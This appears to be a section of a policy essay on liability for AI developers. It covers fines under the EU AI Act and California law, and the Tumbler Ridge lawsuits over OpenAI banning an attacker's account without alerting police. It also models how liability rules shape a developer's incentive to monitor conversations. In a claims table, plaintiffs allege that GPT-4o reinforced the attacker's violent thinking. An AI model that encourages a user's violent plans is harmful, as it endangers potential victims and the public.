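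Ball and Weil disagree about who should decide how much safety is enough. Under Ball's proposal, auditors can check for precautions long before anyone is hurt, but a developer gains little by doing more than the auditors require. Weil's proposal would give the developer, which knows its own model best, a reason to do more, but it depends on courts to put a dollar value on risks they have never valued before. Ball suggests a possible compromise, in which the full safe harbour would apply only up to a set amount of harm, such as $500 million of property damage.

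### Fines for breaking safety rules

Regulators can also fine a developer for poor precautions without waiting for a victim to sue. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, starting in August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

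California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, has lower penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report critical incidents to the state, but it does not require an outside audit. The legal duty to follow the plan makes a developer's promises more credible but also gives it a reason to promise less.

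For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, while California's $1 million penalty is about half an hour's revenue. That penalty could still matter if a developer committed many violations or feared the publicity. California's law also concentrates on catastrophic risks, which it defines as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer's decision not to report one potential gunman to the police is a different kind of case, and the dispute over it has gone to court.

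### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

In April 2026, victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco. Students, the principal and school staff filed another 30 in September, including claims for psychological harm. On 21 September, the province of British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. It wants them to repay what the disaster cost the public, and it wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it handles violent conversations.

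In the column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, South Korean lawyer 정 (2026) separates what OpenAI admits from what the plaintiffs have yet to prove. The table shows where matters stood in late October 2026.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the attacker's account in June 2025 and did not tell the police | OpenAI admits this |
| The safety team recommended telling the police, but management chose only to ban the account | Alleged; OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved |
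| The conversations did not meet the threshold for a police referral | OpenAI's position, based on its own threshold |
| GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, was a defective product that reinforced violent thinking | Alleged |
| A report to the police would have prevented the attack | Not proven |
| OpenAI is legally responsible for the victims' losses | For the courts to decide |

The court has to decide whether the threshold OpenAI set for itself was as careful as the law requires. Altman's apology for not alerting the police is not an admission of legal responsibility.

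If OpenAI loses on the claim that it did not report what it saw, other developers will have to reconsider when they call the police. If it loses on the claim that its model encouraged the attacker, they will have to reconsider how their models respond, whether or not anybody reads the conversations.

Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that OpenAI has not answered a journalist who asked whether its systems ever flagged the attacker's second account. If they did, the company had a second chance to act. OpenAI may be silent out of normal caution during a lawsuit, but Levi would also expect silence from a supplier that fears punishment. The plaintiffs are asking for the conversations and the records of OpenAI's internal decisions, so the courts may find out whether the account was flagged.

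### A reason not to look

OpenAI is in this position partly because it searched for violent conversations. If it hadn't, it would have had no ban to explain and no employees urging it to call the police. 정 calls it a paradox that a company may carry more responsibility if it examines dangerous conversations than if it examines nothing. Negligent entrustment creates the same problem, because someone who lends a gun is liable only if they had reason to think the borrower was dangerous.

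An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Ten users of a model each plan an attack that would cause $50 million of harm. If the developer does not monitor conversations, all ten attacks happen, and each victim has a 10% chance of winning full compensation from the developer. Monitoring costs $20 million, reveals six of the plans and stops three of them. Of the seven attacks that still happen, the developer had seen warnings of three, and those victims have an 80% chance of winning. The other four victims still have a 10% chance. Monitoring prevents $150 million of harm, but it raises the developer's expected total cost from $50 million to $160 million.

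The next table compares this rule with some alternatives.

| Legal rule | Cost without monitoring | Cost with monitoring | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays mainly for dangers it knew about | $50 million | $160 million | Not monitoring |
| The same, but reporting a danger cuts the chance of paying to 10% | $50 million | $55 million | Not monitoring |
| Duty to monitor, with an 80% chance of paying for each attack if it does not | $400 million | $160 million | Monitoring |
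| Duty to monitor and protection for reporting | $400 million | $55 million | Monitoring |
| Strict liability | $500 million | $370 million | Monitoring |
| Ball's safe harbour, if auditors require monitoring | $50 million | $20 million | Monitoring |

Protecting developers that report dangers removes most of the disincentive to monitor, but in this example monitoring still costs the developer slightly more than it saves. A duty to monitor does more because ignorance is no longer a defence. Strict liability also works, since the developer pays whether or not it knew of the danger. Monitoring then saves the developer $130 million, which is exactly the harm prevented minus the cost of monitoring. Ball's safe harbour is cheapest for the developer, but victims of the seven remaining attacks would get nothing from the developer unless they could prove something like recklessness.

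The disincentive may be weaker in practice than in the example. American law requires companies to report the sexual images of children they find, but not to search for them, and OpenAI still reports large numbers of them. Developers have other reasons to look for misuse, including their reputation and their employees' wishes. Still, other developers' lawyers will know that OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits over an account it found and banned.

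If any report to the police shielded a developer from lawsuits, it would report almost everyone it flagged and swamp the police. The law could instead protect developers that follow a reasonable procedure, even when they decide not to report. 정 recommends settling in advance who decides whether to report and how they judge whether a threat is specific, has a target and is imminent. The company should then keep a record of its reasons that nobody can alter later.

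A developer can also face legal trouble for reporting a user. 정 explains that in South Korea, a developer that voluntarily gives a user's conversations to investigators could face a dispute over whether the danger to life was urgent enough to justify it under privacy law. No South Korean statute requires private platforms to report plans for ordinary violent crimes. A law that protected developers only from victims' lawsuits would leave them open to lawsuits from wrongly reported users, so the protection would also have to cover reports made in good faith.

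A duty to monitor would conflict with some privacy arrangements that developers offer. A developer that keeps no records of a hospital's use may be protecting patients, avoiding creating evidence, or both, and a court could not easily tell which. The duty could allow automated checks that keep the text on the customer's own systems, which OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed, as long as someone has to act on the alerts.

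Developers of open-weight models could not comply at all. Exempting them would reward developers for releasing models in the form that is hardest to police, but holding them to the same duty could end such releases and their benefits for research and competition. Ball thinks almost any liability regime would amount to strict liability for open-weight models, since a court could always find that a hosted version would have been safer. He would let a separate private regulator write standards for open-weight models. These could cover testing before release, since the developer cannot take the model back afterwards.

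Finally, a promise of protection does less to encourage disclosure if other governments can still punish the developer. OpenAI is based in California, but the attack happened in British Columbia, and the province is suing over it. If California protected developers that disclosed misuse and British Columbia did not, a developer would still have reason to keep quiet about a Canadian case. Russia would likewise have reason to keep quiet if only the United States promised to forgive it.
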